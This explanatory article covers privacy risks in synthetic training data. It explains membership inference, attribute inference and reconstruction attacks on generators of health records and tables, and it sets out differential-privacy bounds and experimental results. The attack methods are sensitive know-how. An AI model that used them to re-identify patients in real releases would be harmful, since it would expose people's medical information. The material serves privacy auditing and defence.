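# Synthetic training data and reverse-engineering: what a generator's outputs reveal, and how to protect them

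## How synthetic training data is made and what an attacker could learn from it

Synthetic data is data that a computer model produces to stand in for real records, text or images. The model, called the generator, first trains on real data (the source data) and learns its patterns. It can then produce as many new records as its owner wants, and other people can analyse those records or train their own models on them. Much of the appeal is privacy. No row of a synthetic table belongs to a real person, so the table looks safe to share even when the original is not.

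Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, list the United Nations, the Royal Society and the OECD among the advocates of synthetic data, and the United States, Britain and Israel among the countries that have begun using it to release census data. They also cite the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose claim that synthesis makes re-identification "virtually impossible" is too strong, because a generator can memorise source records and reproduce them. Even outputs that copy no one's record can carry statistical traces of the people in the source data. How much the outputs reveal about a person depends on the generator, the person and what the attacker can see.

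### From patient records to a diagnostic model

A hospital might want to help a company build a diagnostic model. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) explain in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* that hospitals have become interested in synthetic health records because privacy concerns, institutional rules and regulation restrict access to real ones. So the hospital trains a generator on its patient records without sharing the records themselves.

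Many recent generators treat each patient as a chronological sequence of coded events, such as an admission, a blood test or a prescription. The generator learns to predict each event from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Training sets the generator's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The hospital then samples invented patients from the generator, event by event, and sends a file of them to the company. The company trains its diagnostic model, called the downstream model, on this file. Developers commonly judge a downstream model by training it on synthetic records and testing it on real ones. *SynEHR* (2026), which presents a generator of health records, uses this test for models that predict acute respiratory failure, shock and death. The pipeline for text is similar, though the data holder often fine-tunes an existing language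 model (trains it a little further) on private documents.

Four things may now be exposed: the synthetic data, query access to the generator, the generator's weights, and the downstream model. The company's engineers see the synthetic data, and so does everyone else if the hospital publishes the file. An attack by someone who has this file but no access to the generator is an outputs-only attack. The hospital might also let partners log in and request new records from the generator, perhaps of patients with a particular condition. Ganev and De Cristofaro write that until about 2022 suppliers typically made one synthetic dataset and discarded the generator, whereas newer products let customers work with the generator directly. The weights would normally stay with the hospital's data team and its software supplier, unless the hospital publishes the generator for download. The downstream model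 reaches the clinics that buy the diagnostic tool. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) examines a release in which outsiders receive the downstream model but never see the generator or the synthetic data.

These exposures can be ranked by how much they reveal about the patients. Someone who holds the weights can run the generator, and so can do anything that query access allows. Someone with query access can produce a file like the one the company received. If the company's model was trained only on that file, it can contain no more information about the patients than the file did. This ranking holds as long as the hospital does not use the source data again after training the generator, for instance to filter the outputs against real records.

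Research papers label levels of access inconsistently, so a reader comparing two "black-box" results has to check what each attacker had. *TAPAS* (2022), by Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, presents a toolbox for attacking synthetic data. Its "black-box" attacker knows the generator's algorithm exactly and can run it on any dataset, while its "no-box" attacker knows nothing about the generator. Ganev and De Cristofaro use "black-box" to mean query access to the trained generator. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) uses it for an attacker who has only the generated data.

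### What an attacker might want

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the source data. The attacker must already have the record or a good part of it, but membership can reveal what the people in the source data have in common. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) points out that if a model was trained on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data can reveal that the person has the disease. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the concrete case of a published model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An attacker who has someone's blood results and establishes membership learns that this person has cancer, which the blood results alone may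 not show. If the hospital in the example had trained its generator on everyone it ever admitted, membership would reveal much less.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a source record and infers an unknown field. An employer might know a worker's age, postcode and dates of sick leave, and want to learn their psychiatric history. Researchers disagree about what counts as a breach. If synthetic records show that smokers have more lung disease, anyone can make a better guess about any smoker, including those whose records were not in the source data. Shokri and colleagues argue that no one can prevent this kind of inference without making the model useless, because the correlation holds for the whole population. Ganev and De Cristofaro count a violation only when the synthetic data reveals significantly more about a person in the source data than it would have without that person's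 record. That standard seems right, but it makes attribute attacks harder to score. Houssiau and colleagues therefore assign the target's sensitive field at random before training. General medical knowledge then doesn't help the attacker, so any success beyond guessing must come from the record itself.

Data extraction goes further, since the attacker recovers source records, exactly or nearly, without having them beforehand. With query access to a generator of patient histories, an attacker could supply the beginning of a real history and see whether the generator completes it as the hospital recorded it. An attacker who has only the outputs depends on the copy already being in the file. The harm is the same as in an ordinary leak of medical records, but a synthetic patient who matches a real one may be a coincidence, especially if the record is common. Houssiau and colleagues count a match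 as a privacy problem only if the record is more likely to appear when the real patient was in the source data.

Model extraction targets the generator itself, including its abilities, instructions or weights. Knolle and colleagues note that users can steal a medical model's parameters just by observing its predictions. The hospital's first loss would be commercial, because a competitor would benefit from the generator without paying for it or agreeing to any conditions of use. Patients could also be harmed, because an attacker who reconstructs the weights can try attacks that need more than the generator's outputs.

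### The membership game

Researchers mostly measure leakage through membership inference, which is simple to score. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) also justify its use on the grounds that protection against it implies protection against attribute inference and the reconstruction of records. The usual set-up is a game between the data holder and an attacker. In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) adapted this game to the release of a synthetic dataset. In the hospital's case, it would run as follows.

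1. The attacker picks a target record, say that of a neighbour.
2. The hospital draws a random set of other patients and secretly flips a coin. On heads it adds the neighbour to the set. On tails it adds some other patient instead.
3. The hospital trains a generator on the set and samples a synthetic dataset.
4. The attacker receives the synthetic dataset, uses whatever background knowledge the rules allow, and guesses whether the neighbour was in the set.
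5. The attacker wins if the guess is right.

The same game can test what an attacker learns from query access, the weights or the downstream model, by giving the attacker one of these in the fourth step. Over many rounds, the true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly names as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly names as members. Stadler and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is zero for blind guessing and one for an attacker who receives the real data and can look the neighbour up.

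The choice of target changes what the score measures. Stadler and colleagues keep the same target from round to round, so their score measures the risk to one person. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version for ordinary machine-learning models in which the data holder draws the candidate at random, so the score measures the average risk over everybody.

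To guess well, the attacker needs to know how the outputs differ depending on whether the neighbour is in the source data. Shokri and colleagues invented shadow models for this purpose. These are copies of the model under attack that the attacker trains on data of known membership. In Stadler and colleagues' attack on synthetic data, the attacker collects reference records from the same population, draws several training sets from them, trains a generator on each, samples synthetic datasets and labels them "out". The attacker then adds the neighbour's record to each training set, repeats the process and labels the new datasets "in". A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from summary features such as averages, histograms and correlations, and the attacker applies it to the dataset that the hospital released. The attack requires the hospital's training algorithm, comparable patient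 data and enough computing power. *Finding Connections* (2026), a study of synthetic databases with several linked tables, calls such assumptions implausible in that setting, because people release synthetic data where comparable real data is unavailable. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, add that a data holder can defeat these attacks by keeping the generator's implementation secret, though their own attack still needs reference data. These objections apply to outsiders, but not to a hospital checking its own generator, which has everything the attack requires.

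Such a check, a deliberate attack by the data holder, is called a privacy audit. It often uses canaries, which are artificial records that the data holder plants in the source data to look for their traces later. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) write two sets of 3,000 canaries by the same recipe, insert one set and hold the other back as a control. If the attack scores the inserted canaries higher than the control set, training must have caused the difference. Stibbe and colleagues attach a random label, A or B, to each patient's history, so medical knowledge cannot help predict it. They tested this on a generator that they had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients. On a scale where zero means no preference for the correct label and one means complete confidence in it, the average was 0.97 for those patients and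 almost exactly zero for 28,560 others. This shows that the test works, but it does not estimate how much a normally trained generator leaks. The design of the canaries also affects the result. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of memorisation in neural networks, recommends highly unusual canaries for approximating the worst case and ordinary-looking ones for something nearer the average.

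### Why average accuracy misleads

Counting how often the attacker wins is a poor way to score the game, because the average can hide an attack that exposes a few people completely. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and tosses a coin for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user, which makes it useless.

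Real attacks fail in the same way. A simple attack, which labels a record a member when the model's error on it is low, was 60% accurate against an image classifier trained by Carlini and colleagues. On the 1% of images where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, and its overall accuracy came from recognising non-members. The opposite case is more worrying for patients. Knolle and colleagues tested diagnostic models trained on real medical data and found near-perfect attacks on a few patients in datasets where the overall result looked close to guessing.

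Averages have a second problem, which is that tests usually make half the candidates members. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), the account of a public competition in attacking synthetic tables, describes test sets with that split. In practice most candidates are non-members, and Rezaei and Liu (2020) argued in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that false alarms then make many published attacks impractical.

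Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the hospital's source data. The attack finds 40 of those 100.

| False positive rate | Members named | Non-members named | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | about 29% |
| 0.1% | 40 of 100 | about 10 of 9,900 | about 80% |

On a test set split evenly between members and non-members, nearly 98% of the accusations from the attack in the first row would be correct. On the realistic list, most of the people it flags were never in the data. Even so, an insurer whose suspicion about someone rises from 1% to 29% has learned something and might act on it. The second row describes a much stronger attack, since raising the threshold for an accusation normally reduces true positives as well as false ones.

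Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. Neither rate depends on how common members are, so a reader can combine them with whatever proportion of members applies to their case. The test set must be large, because with 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% is a single record.

### Lower and upper bounds on leakage

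A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much information leaks, because a better attack might extract more. When an attack fails, it shows very little, because the patients may be safe, the attack may be weak, or it may work on a handful of people without noticeably changing the average result.

An upper bound on leakage requires a proof. The main tool is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change a procedure's output, with the limit set by a parameter called epsilon. The limit holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, but it may be far above the actual leakage because it has to cover the worst case. Similarity metrics, which score how close synthetic records are to source records, do not provide an upper bound.

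The two kinds of evidence can contradict each other. Suppose the hospital's supplier has a proof that no attack's true positive rate can exceed 20 times its false positive rate. An auditor then correctly identifies 40% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, a ratio of 40. If the test was large enough to rule out luck, either the proof is wrong or the software doesn't correctly implement the method it covers. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses this logic to audit differential privacy libraries. If the auditor had reached a ratio of only 5, the highest ratio any attack could reach might still be anywhere between 5 and 20.

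*Finding Connections* observes that what an attack finds using only the outputs is a lower bound on what someone with the weights could find. But a failed attack on the synthetic file is no reassurance about the weights. A proof about the weights also covers the file and the company's diagnostic model, provided that neither draws on the patient records again, whereas a proof that covers only the file does not protect the generator.

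## What can be proved about leakage from a generator's outputs

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough statistical questions about a dataset can work out most of the private facts in it. A synthetic table is open to the same attack, because anyone who holds it can count the rows that match a condition and get approximate answers about the source data. Dinur and Nissim's result led to the definition of differential privacy, which limits what any attack can achieve.

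### Accurate counts give records away

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) restates the result in a form that applies to hospital data. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a table of n patients except one yes-or-no field, such as HIV status. The attacker asks only how many patients with certain known characteristics are HIV positive. The questions never name a patient, and every answer may be somewhat wrong.

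In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible subset of the n patients, which takes 2^n questions, and then picks any list of HIV statuses that fits all the answers. If each answer is off by at most αn, the list is wrong about at most 4αn patients. When α is 5%, the attacker gets at least 80% of the statuses right.

To prove this, suppose a list is wrong about more than 4αn patients. More than 2αn of those mistakes must be of the same kind, say positive patients whom the list marks as negative. One of the questions covers exactly these patients, and on that question the list's count differs from the true count by more than 2αn. The answer is within αn of the true count, so it is more than αn from the list's count, and the attacker would have rejected the list.

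Nobody can ask 2^n questions about a real hospital. The second version needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the solution quickly. But it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of n. For 10,000 patients, that means well below 100 patients, or 1%. Counts over small combinations of characteristics, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, can also work in place of random questions.

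This matters for synthetic data because much of its purpose is to preserve such counts. The first attack shows that no synthetic table can be accurate to within 5% on every possible count and still hide the patients' HIV statuses. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) adapts the second attack for practical use. The attacker picks statistics that the synthetic data should preserve, then searches for the secret values that come closest to reproducing them.

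The theorem doesn't show that every useful synthetic table leaks, though. The square root of n is also roughly the size of ordinary sampling error, so a generator that had learned the population perfectly, but nothing specific to these 10,000 patients, would typically miss their true counts by up to about 50. The fast attack therefore works best when the generator has reproduced chance features of its own sample. A file of 10,000 synthetic patients also adds sampling noise of its own, which mostly disappears if the hospital publishes a million. *SoK* (2026), a review of reconstruction attacks on synthetic tables, lists as an open question whether successful attacks exploit memorised records or knowledge of the population.

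Blocking reconstruction does not make a release private. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a data holder who publishes a random half of the real records. No attacker can reconstruct 75% of the secrets, because many are missing, but everyone in the published half is fully exposed.

### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorising them

A generator that learned only what patients have in common would be safer. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for some kinds of data, learning this way reduces accuracy. The paper studied classifiers, which assign labels to examples. It defined memorisation as how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly after training on the full dataset than after training on the dataset without that example. A large difference means that the model could not have predicted the label from the other data.

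Many datasets contain a few common subgroups and a long tail of rare ones. In a set of n examples, many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1 in n, so they will turn up again, and a model that has memorised its one example will do better on them. Others are so rare that memorising their one example is useless. A single example doesn't show which kind of subgroup it came from, so the learner has to memorise both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

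Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subgroup. A learner that fits none of these has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% in a task with ten classes.

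Later work supports the argument. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a separate information-theoretic proof that accurate learners must memorise such one-off examples, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

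None of this is a theorem about generators, and memorising a label is much less than memorising a patient's history, but it still creates a problem for the hospital. If only one source patient had a disease that the company's diagnostic model must recognise, the synthetic file has to carry information from that patient's record unless the generator learned about the disease elsewhere. A generator built on a language model may have learned about it from public medical texts.

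### Differential privacy and the limit on membership inference

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition of differential privacy. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a generator and sampling a file. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

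Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one patient can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Data holders usually meet this condition by adding random noise during training. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below 1 as strong and values below 10 as reasonable. δ has to be very small, preferably well under 1/n, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's complete record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

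The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the target's record and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Whatever method the attacker uses, there is some set S of outputs that lead to the verdict "member". The probability that M(D) falls in S is the attack's true positive rate, and the probability that M(D′) falls in S is its false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

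true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's computing power or knowledge of the other patients. The following limits assume a negligible delta.

| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | no useful limit | no useful limit | 30% |

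At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula allows a true positive rate of 100% at either of the first two false positive rates. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit, but at this epsilon it only lowers the maximum to 99.97%.

The same factor limits how much a release can change someone's confidence that a person was in the source data. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person was in it. After seeing the synthetic file, the insurer can be at most 2.7% sure if epsilon is 1, about 36% sure if it is 4, and about 97% sure if it is 8.

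But a single pair of epsilon and delta can make a procedure look less private than it is. Most procedures satisfy the definition for a range of pairs, which together give a curve of the highest true positive rate an attack can achieve at each false positive rate. For a single release of statistics with Gaussian noise, tuned to an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, the exact limit on the true positive rate is about 25% at a 1% false positive rate. A data holder who reports the whole curve can therefore sometimes justify an epsilon that looks useless in the table.

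### One limit for several kinds of attack

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2025) uses this curve to cover attackers who want to learn more than membership. The attacker knows every source record except the target's and has some prior idea of what that record might contain. The attacker may try to infer one field, reconstruct the whole record, or single the person out with a description that fits nobody else in the data, such as "a Colombian woman over 60 who speaks Mandarin".

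The same limit applies to all three attacks. Call the attacker's best chance of success without the release the baseline. With the release, that chance is at most the highest true positive rate any membership attack could reach at a false positive rate equal to the baseline. This is because a release made without the target's record contains nothing specific to it, so the attacker's guess matches the record no more often than the baseline. The definition limits how much more often the guess can match when the record is included. The table above therefore applies here too. If an attacker would guess a patient's postcode correctly 1% of the time without the release, a release with an epsilon of 1 raises that to at most 2.7%.

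Using the whole curve makes a large difference in practice. The US Census Bureau released state-level data from the 2020 census with an epsilon of 10.6. According to Kulynych and colleagues, a standard formula limits an attacker's worst-case gain over the baseline only to something above 99 percentage points, while a more elaborate method lowers the limit to 73 and their own lowers it to 52. In a test on a text classifier, the tighter analysis let them add about 20% less noise for the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

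They warn that a data holder could make a release look safe by choosing a convenient baseline, and one of their own figures can also mislead. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the attacker's gain from the census release at under 0.001 percentage points. But guessing that everyone is healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, so even an attack that identified every sick person would gain only 0.01 percentage points.

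### Reusing the output and reusing the data

Ponomareva and colleagues describe a property called post-processing, which means that no computation on the output of a differentially private procedure can weaken its guarantee unless the computation uses the source data again. This holds because any outcome of the later computation corresponds to some set of outputs of the original procedure, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every such set. If the hospital trains its generator with differential privacy, it can sample as many synthetic patients as it likes without further loss of privacy.

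Using the source data again weakens the privacy guarantee, and the rules of composition determine by how much. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons and deltas add up. If the hospital trains a new generator on the same patients every year with an epsilon of 1, four years of files have a combined epsilon of 4. For someone who collects all four, the limit on the true positive rate at 1% false positives rises from 2.7% to 55%. If each generator instead trains on a separate group of patients, the combined epsilon stays at 1.

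Adding up the epsilons of many small steps overstates the total privacy loss, which matters because training a generator can involve thousands of steps. For a hundred steps with an epsilon of 0.1 each, addition gives a total of 10. A tighter bound, from the advanced composition theorem, gives about 5.9 but adds 0.00001 to delta. Modern accounting software tracks the loss even more precisely.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once. If one person contributes k records, the effective epsilon for that person is k times as large, and delta grows as well. Ponomareva and colleagues emphasise that protection weakens gradually, so a user with two accounts goes from an epsilon of 1 to 2. But five records with an epsilon of 1 each are enough to raise the effective epsilon to 5, and the formula then no longer gives a useful limit at 1% false positives.

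### What the definition leaves unprotected

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population, such as the link between smoking and lung disease. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards agency NIST replaced with a final version in 2025, explains that if a differentially private analysis harms you, the same harm could have happened without your record in the dataset. That is a reasonable limit for a guarantee to individuals, but it does not protect a group that would prefer no one to know the pattern.

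Secrets that appear in many records are a more practical problem. The guarantee protects whatever privacy unit the data holder has chosen, such as one document or everything one person contributed. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a customer who mentions the same account number in several chats with a bank's assistant. Protecting each chat separately may not stop a model from learning the number. Treating all of a customer's chats as one unit solves that problem, but it doesn't cover a family whose members each discuss a relative's illness. Group privacy gives the family some protection, which weakens with each additional person who mentions the illness.

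A guarantee that covers a larger unit protects more but is harder to achieve. A group of hospitals, for example, might want a guarantee that covers all of a hospital's patients as one unit. Ponomareva and colleagues say that fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy typically takes at least tens of thousands of units, and few projects could recruit that many hospitals. For text from the open internet, Kulynych and colleagues think protecting individuals is often infeasible, because information about one person is scattered over many documents. The guarantee then applies to each document, and readers who assume it applies to each person will overestimate the protection.

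The definition also does not protect the generator as a product. It limits the influence of each record, so a competitor could copy all of the generator's general abilities from its outputs without violating the guarantee.

### Whether hiding the generator adds protection

Because of post-processing, a synthetic file is at least as private as the generator that produced it. It might be much more private, since the company sees only samples, not the weights. Researchers call this possible extra protection "privacy amplification" and have so far proved it only for very simple generators.

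Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*. The generator is a grid of numbers, and multiplying it by a list of input numbers, called the seed, produces a synthetic record. The data holder adds Gaussian noise to the grid after training to protect it.

If the attacker can choose the seed, hiding the generator gives no extra protection in the worst case. An attacker could recover the whole noisy grid by probing it one column at a time, but Pierquin and colleagues proved that even a single output can leak as much as the grid itself. This is because, for any seed, there are two neighbouring datasets whose difference lies entirely in the direction that the seed probes. The result is stronger when the noise enters during training, because the attacker can then take any two datasets that differ in one label and find a seed whose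 output distinguishes them as well as the full model would. This is a warning for data holders who offer query access, although a typical dataset may leak less than the worst one.

Keeping the random seeds secret reduces leakage. Adding a patient shifts the numbers in the grid, but each number in the seed is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average output stays at zero. Only the spread of the outputs changes, by a small amount. Pierquin and colleagues measure leakage by the Rényi divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are and is used to define a variant of differential privacy. If the seed has d numbers, releasing one output number leaks roughly 1/(2d) as much as releasing the model.

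The benefit shrinks as the file grows. With a seed of 1,000 numbers and ten synthetic records of ten fields each, the corresponding estimate is about 5% of the model's leakage. With 200 such records it reaches 100%, so no benefit remains. These fractions come from Gaussian distributions that approximate the real outputs when d is large. Pierquin and colleagues proved that the approximation improves as d grows, but had to estimate numerically how quickly the Rényi leakage falls.

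*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an unlimited file of synthetic records does not reveal exactly which linear generator produced it. Once the grid is fixed, the records follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, so they reveal only the variances and covariances of the fields. With an unlimited file, an attacker can average out the randomness and learn these exactly. But rotating a grid leaves them unchanged, so many different grids produce the same variances and covariances, and the attacker cannot tell which one the hospital has.

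How much this helps depends on the size of the generator's parameters. Let R be the overall size of the trained grid, measured in units of the added noise. When one record has only a small effect on the grid, the leakage from an unlimited file, as a fraction of the leakage from the generator, is at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1).

When d is 100, this is 2% for R = 1, 67% for R = 10, and 99.5% for R = 100. The number of fields in each synthetic record does not affect these figures. Pierquin and colleagues proved a weaker limit for records with larger effects.

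The simplest case, a generator with a single output field, shows why the magnitude of the trained grid matters. The grid is then an arrow in d dimensions, and even a file of unlimited size reveals only the arrow's length. If the trained arrow is short, the noise from all d dimensions largely determines that length and hides the effect of one patient. If the trained arrow is very long and one patient lengthens it slightly, almost all of that increase remains after the noise is added, so the attacker sees nearly the full effect.

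The general set-up doesn't limit the size of the generator's parameters, so in the worst case the synthetic file has no better privacy guarantee than the generator itself. To claim a better one, the data holder must cap the size of the parameters. Some training methods already do this, either by penalising large values or by cutting them back to a fixed maximum.

Pierquin and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in variational autoencoders, which are small neural networks that turn random numbers into records. They trained each one with differential privacy on one of two datasets that differed in a single record. Each dataset had four records, with three yes-or-no fields per record. An attacker with 3,000 shadow models tried to tell from the synthetic data which dataset a generator had trained on. The attack improved at first as the number of synthetic records grew, but soon levelled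 off, at a lower success rate when the generator took more random numbers as input. Both trends match the linear theory, even though the researchers had not capped the parameters. The example is tiny, but with only eight possible records, the attack was probably close to the best possible, which makes the levelling off more convincing.

These results are much harder to extend to large models. Pierquin and colleagues extend part of their analysis to networks made of several linear layers, and sketch how a nonlinear generator might behave almost linearly when its random inputs vary little. But the sketch bounds a different measure of distance, which does not yet give a privacy guarantee. Unlike a linear generator, a large language model can also store a patient's record and reproduce it word for word. One such output could reveal that the record was in the training data, no matter how many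 other outputs stay hidden. Users also often write the prompts, which gives them some of the control over the input that removes amplification in the linear case. Experiments on text find that outputs leak less than the models that produced them, but a hospital that wants a proven limit on what a large generator's file leaks still has to rely on the generator's own epsilon.

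## Experiments on synthetic tables and health records

A generator trained without differential privacy has no proven limit on what its outputs reveal. The evidence about such generators comes from researchers who attack synthetic tables made from data they hold, so they can check every guess. Some of these attacks identify particular hospital patients almost without error, while others do barely better than chance. Success depends on whose record the attacker is after, how many records the generator trained on, and what the attacker knows about the generator.

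### Shadow models and unusual patients

Stadler and colleagues ran their shadow-model attack on a small scale, with ten shadow models and 10,000 reference records. Each file they attacked held 1,000 synthetic records made from 1,000 real ones. The real records came from two datasets, one from the US census and one from Texas hospitals. In each dataset, they targeted five people chosen at random and five outliers, such as patients with very high bills or an unusually high risk of dying.

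The attack failed almost completely against the people chosen at random. Against four of the five hospital outliers, one version of it had an advantage of more than 0.2 across the three generators tested. An advantage of 0.2 means guessing correctly 60% of the time when half the candidates are members. With CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables, the advantage against one patient was above 0.995, which an average over all records would hide.

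Outliers stand out because a single one can noticeably shift an average. Suppose hospital bills average $20,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. The average for a random set of 1,000 patients will typically differ from that by about $630. Swapping a typical patient for one with a $40,000 bill moves the average by $20, too little to notice. Swapping in a patient with a $2 million bill moves it by nearly $2,000. If the generator preserves the average, the synthetic file reveals that patient's presence in the original data, even if no synthetic patient has a bill anywhere near $2 million. Rare categories have the same effect, since one more patient hardly changes a group of 300 but doubles a group of one.

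It is hard to predict which outliers are at risk. The simplest generator in the study samples every column independently, so it should lose the correlations between columns. On the census data, an attack using simple summary statistics had an advantage of at most 0.36 against this generator. An attack using correlations reached more than 0.68, and the most exposed person was different. A hospital that tests its file with only one set of statistics could therefore judge a patient safe when an attack using another set would expose them.

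Software flaws can also expose outliers. Stadler and colleagues tested two generators that were supposed to satisfy differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1, which limits the attacker's advantage to about 0.11. For two of the five hospital outliers, the advantage was above 0.9. The programs had read each column's range and list of categories directly from the source data, so a patient with a record-high bill widened the range of the synthetic bills. Supplying the ranges and categories separately brought the advantage back within the limit for most outliers.

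Ordinary anonymisation also protects some outliers better than others. Stadler and colleagues tried a procedure described by NHS England, which deletes rows with rare values, caps extreme numbers and merges fine categories. It protected the two hospital outliers whose rows it was likely to delete. Each of the other three was vulnerable to at least one attack with an advantage of 0.7 or more. Synthetic data from a Bayesian network, a model of how columns depend on one another, protected those three better than the NHS England procedure did.

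### Attacks without real reference data

An outsider may have no comparable patient records from which to build shadow models. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guepin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) built the models from synthetic records instead. They attacked two generators on British and American census data, with 1,000 source records each time. They targeted the ten people in each dataset whose records lay farthest, on average, from their five nearest neighbours.

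The attacker trains generators on 2,000 shadow datasets. A classifier then compares the generators' synthetic files by counting how many records in each match the target on combinations of columns, such as age and occupation. These counts, which Houssiau and colleagues introduced to replace general averages, make the attack much more specific to one person.

An attacker with real reference records correctly decided membership 77.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An attacker who instead had query access to the generator and drew 20,000 new records was right 65.5% of the time, which is the study's best-known figure. With only the published file of 1,000 synthetic records, accuracy fell slightly further, to 62.8%. This attacker trains a second generator on the published file and uses its output to build the shadow datasets. A different kind of classifier gave similar results in the two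 settings without real reference records, at 63.3% and 60.2%.

Much of the loss comes from what Guepin and colleagues call double counting. If the target was in the source data, the published file carries a trace of that person, and so does every shadow dataset built from the file, including those meant to exclude the target. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish one trace from two, although the attack requires it to distinguish no trace from one.

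To measure the damage, Guepin and colleagues gave the attacker synthetic records from a generator trained without the target, and accuracy rose to 85.8%. No real attacker can arrange this, but the result shows that synthetic records are realistic enough to replace real ones. The researchers suggest deleting the synthetic records closest to the target before building the shadow datasets, but they had not yet tried this.

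An accuracy of 62.8% is still weak evidence about any one person. If the errors are equally common in both directions, an insurer who thought there was a 1% chance that someone was in the data would raise that estimate to about 1.7% after the attack said they were. The 62.8% figure is also for the most exposed people and assumes an attacker who knows the generator's algorithm. The experiment shows that attackers can succeed without access to real data, but the attack would rarely justify concluding that a particular person was in the data.

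### Comparing densities

Training thousands of generators takes a lot of computation. DOMIAS, an attack that Boris van Breugel and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this step and requires no knowledge of the generator. The attacker estimates how common records like the target's are in the synthetic file and in a reference dataset, then divides the first figure by the second. Suppose patients with a certain combination of age, diagnosis and treatment make up 1 in 10,000 of the reference data but 5 in 10,000 of the synthetic file. The score is 5, which suggests that the generator has overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of its training sample. Without the reference data, the attacker could not tell overfitting from a combination that is common in the population.

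Gen-LRA, the attack by Ward and colleagues, also needs only the synthetic file and reference data, but reverses the comparison:

1. Fit a simple estimate of density to the reference data.
2. Add the target's record to the reference data and fit the estimate again.
3. Find the ten synthetic records closest to the target.
4. Check whether the second estimate makes those ten records more probable than the first did.

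If it does, the target's record helps explain why synthetic records cluster there, and the attacker guesses that it was in the source data. The attacker looks only at the closest records because a single extra record hardly changes the density anywhere else. Each target requires one density estimate, which takes little compute. Ward and colleagues ran their main tests, on 15 datasets and nine kinds of generator, in about 72 hours on one rented machine.

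The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that an attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Gen-LRA's average AUC was 0.68 against Bayesian networks, 0.60 against the diffusion model TabDDPM and 0.53 against CTGAN. In general, the generators that reproduced the data most faithfully also leaked the most. Although CTGAN's average was close to guessing, it was the generator that revealed almost perfectly whether one of Stadler and colleagues' hospital patients was in the training data.

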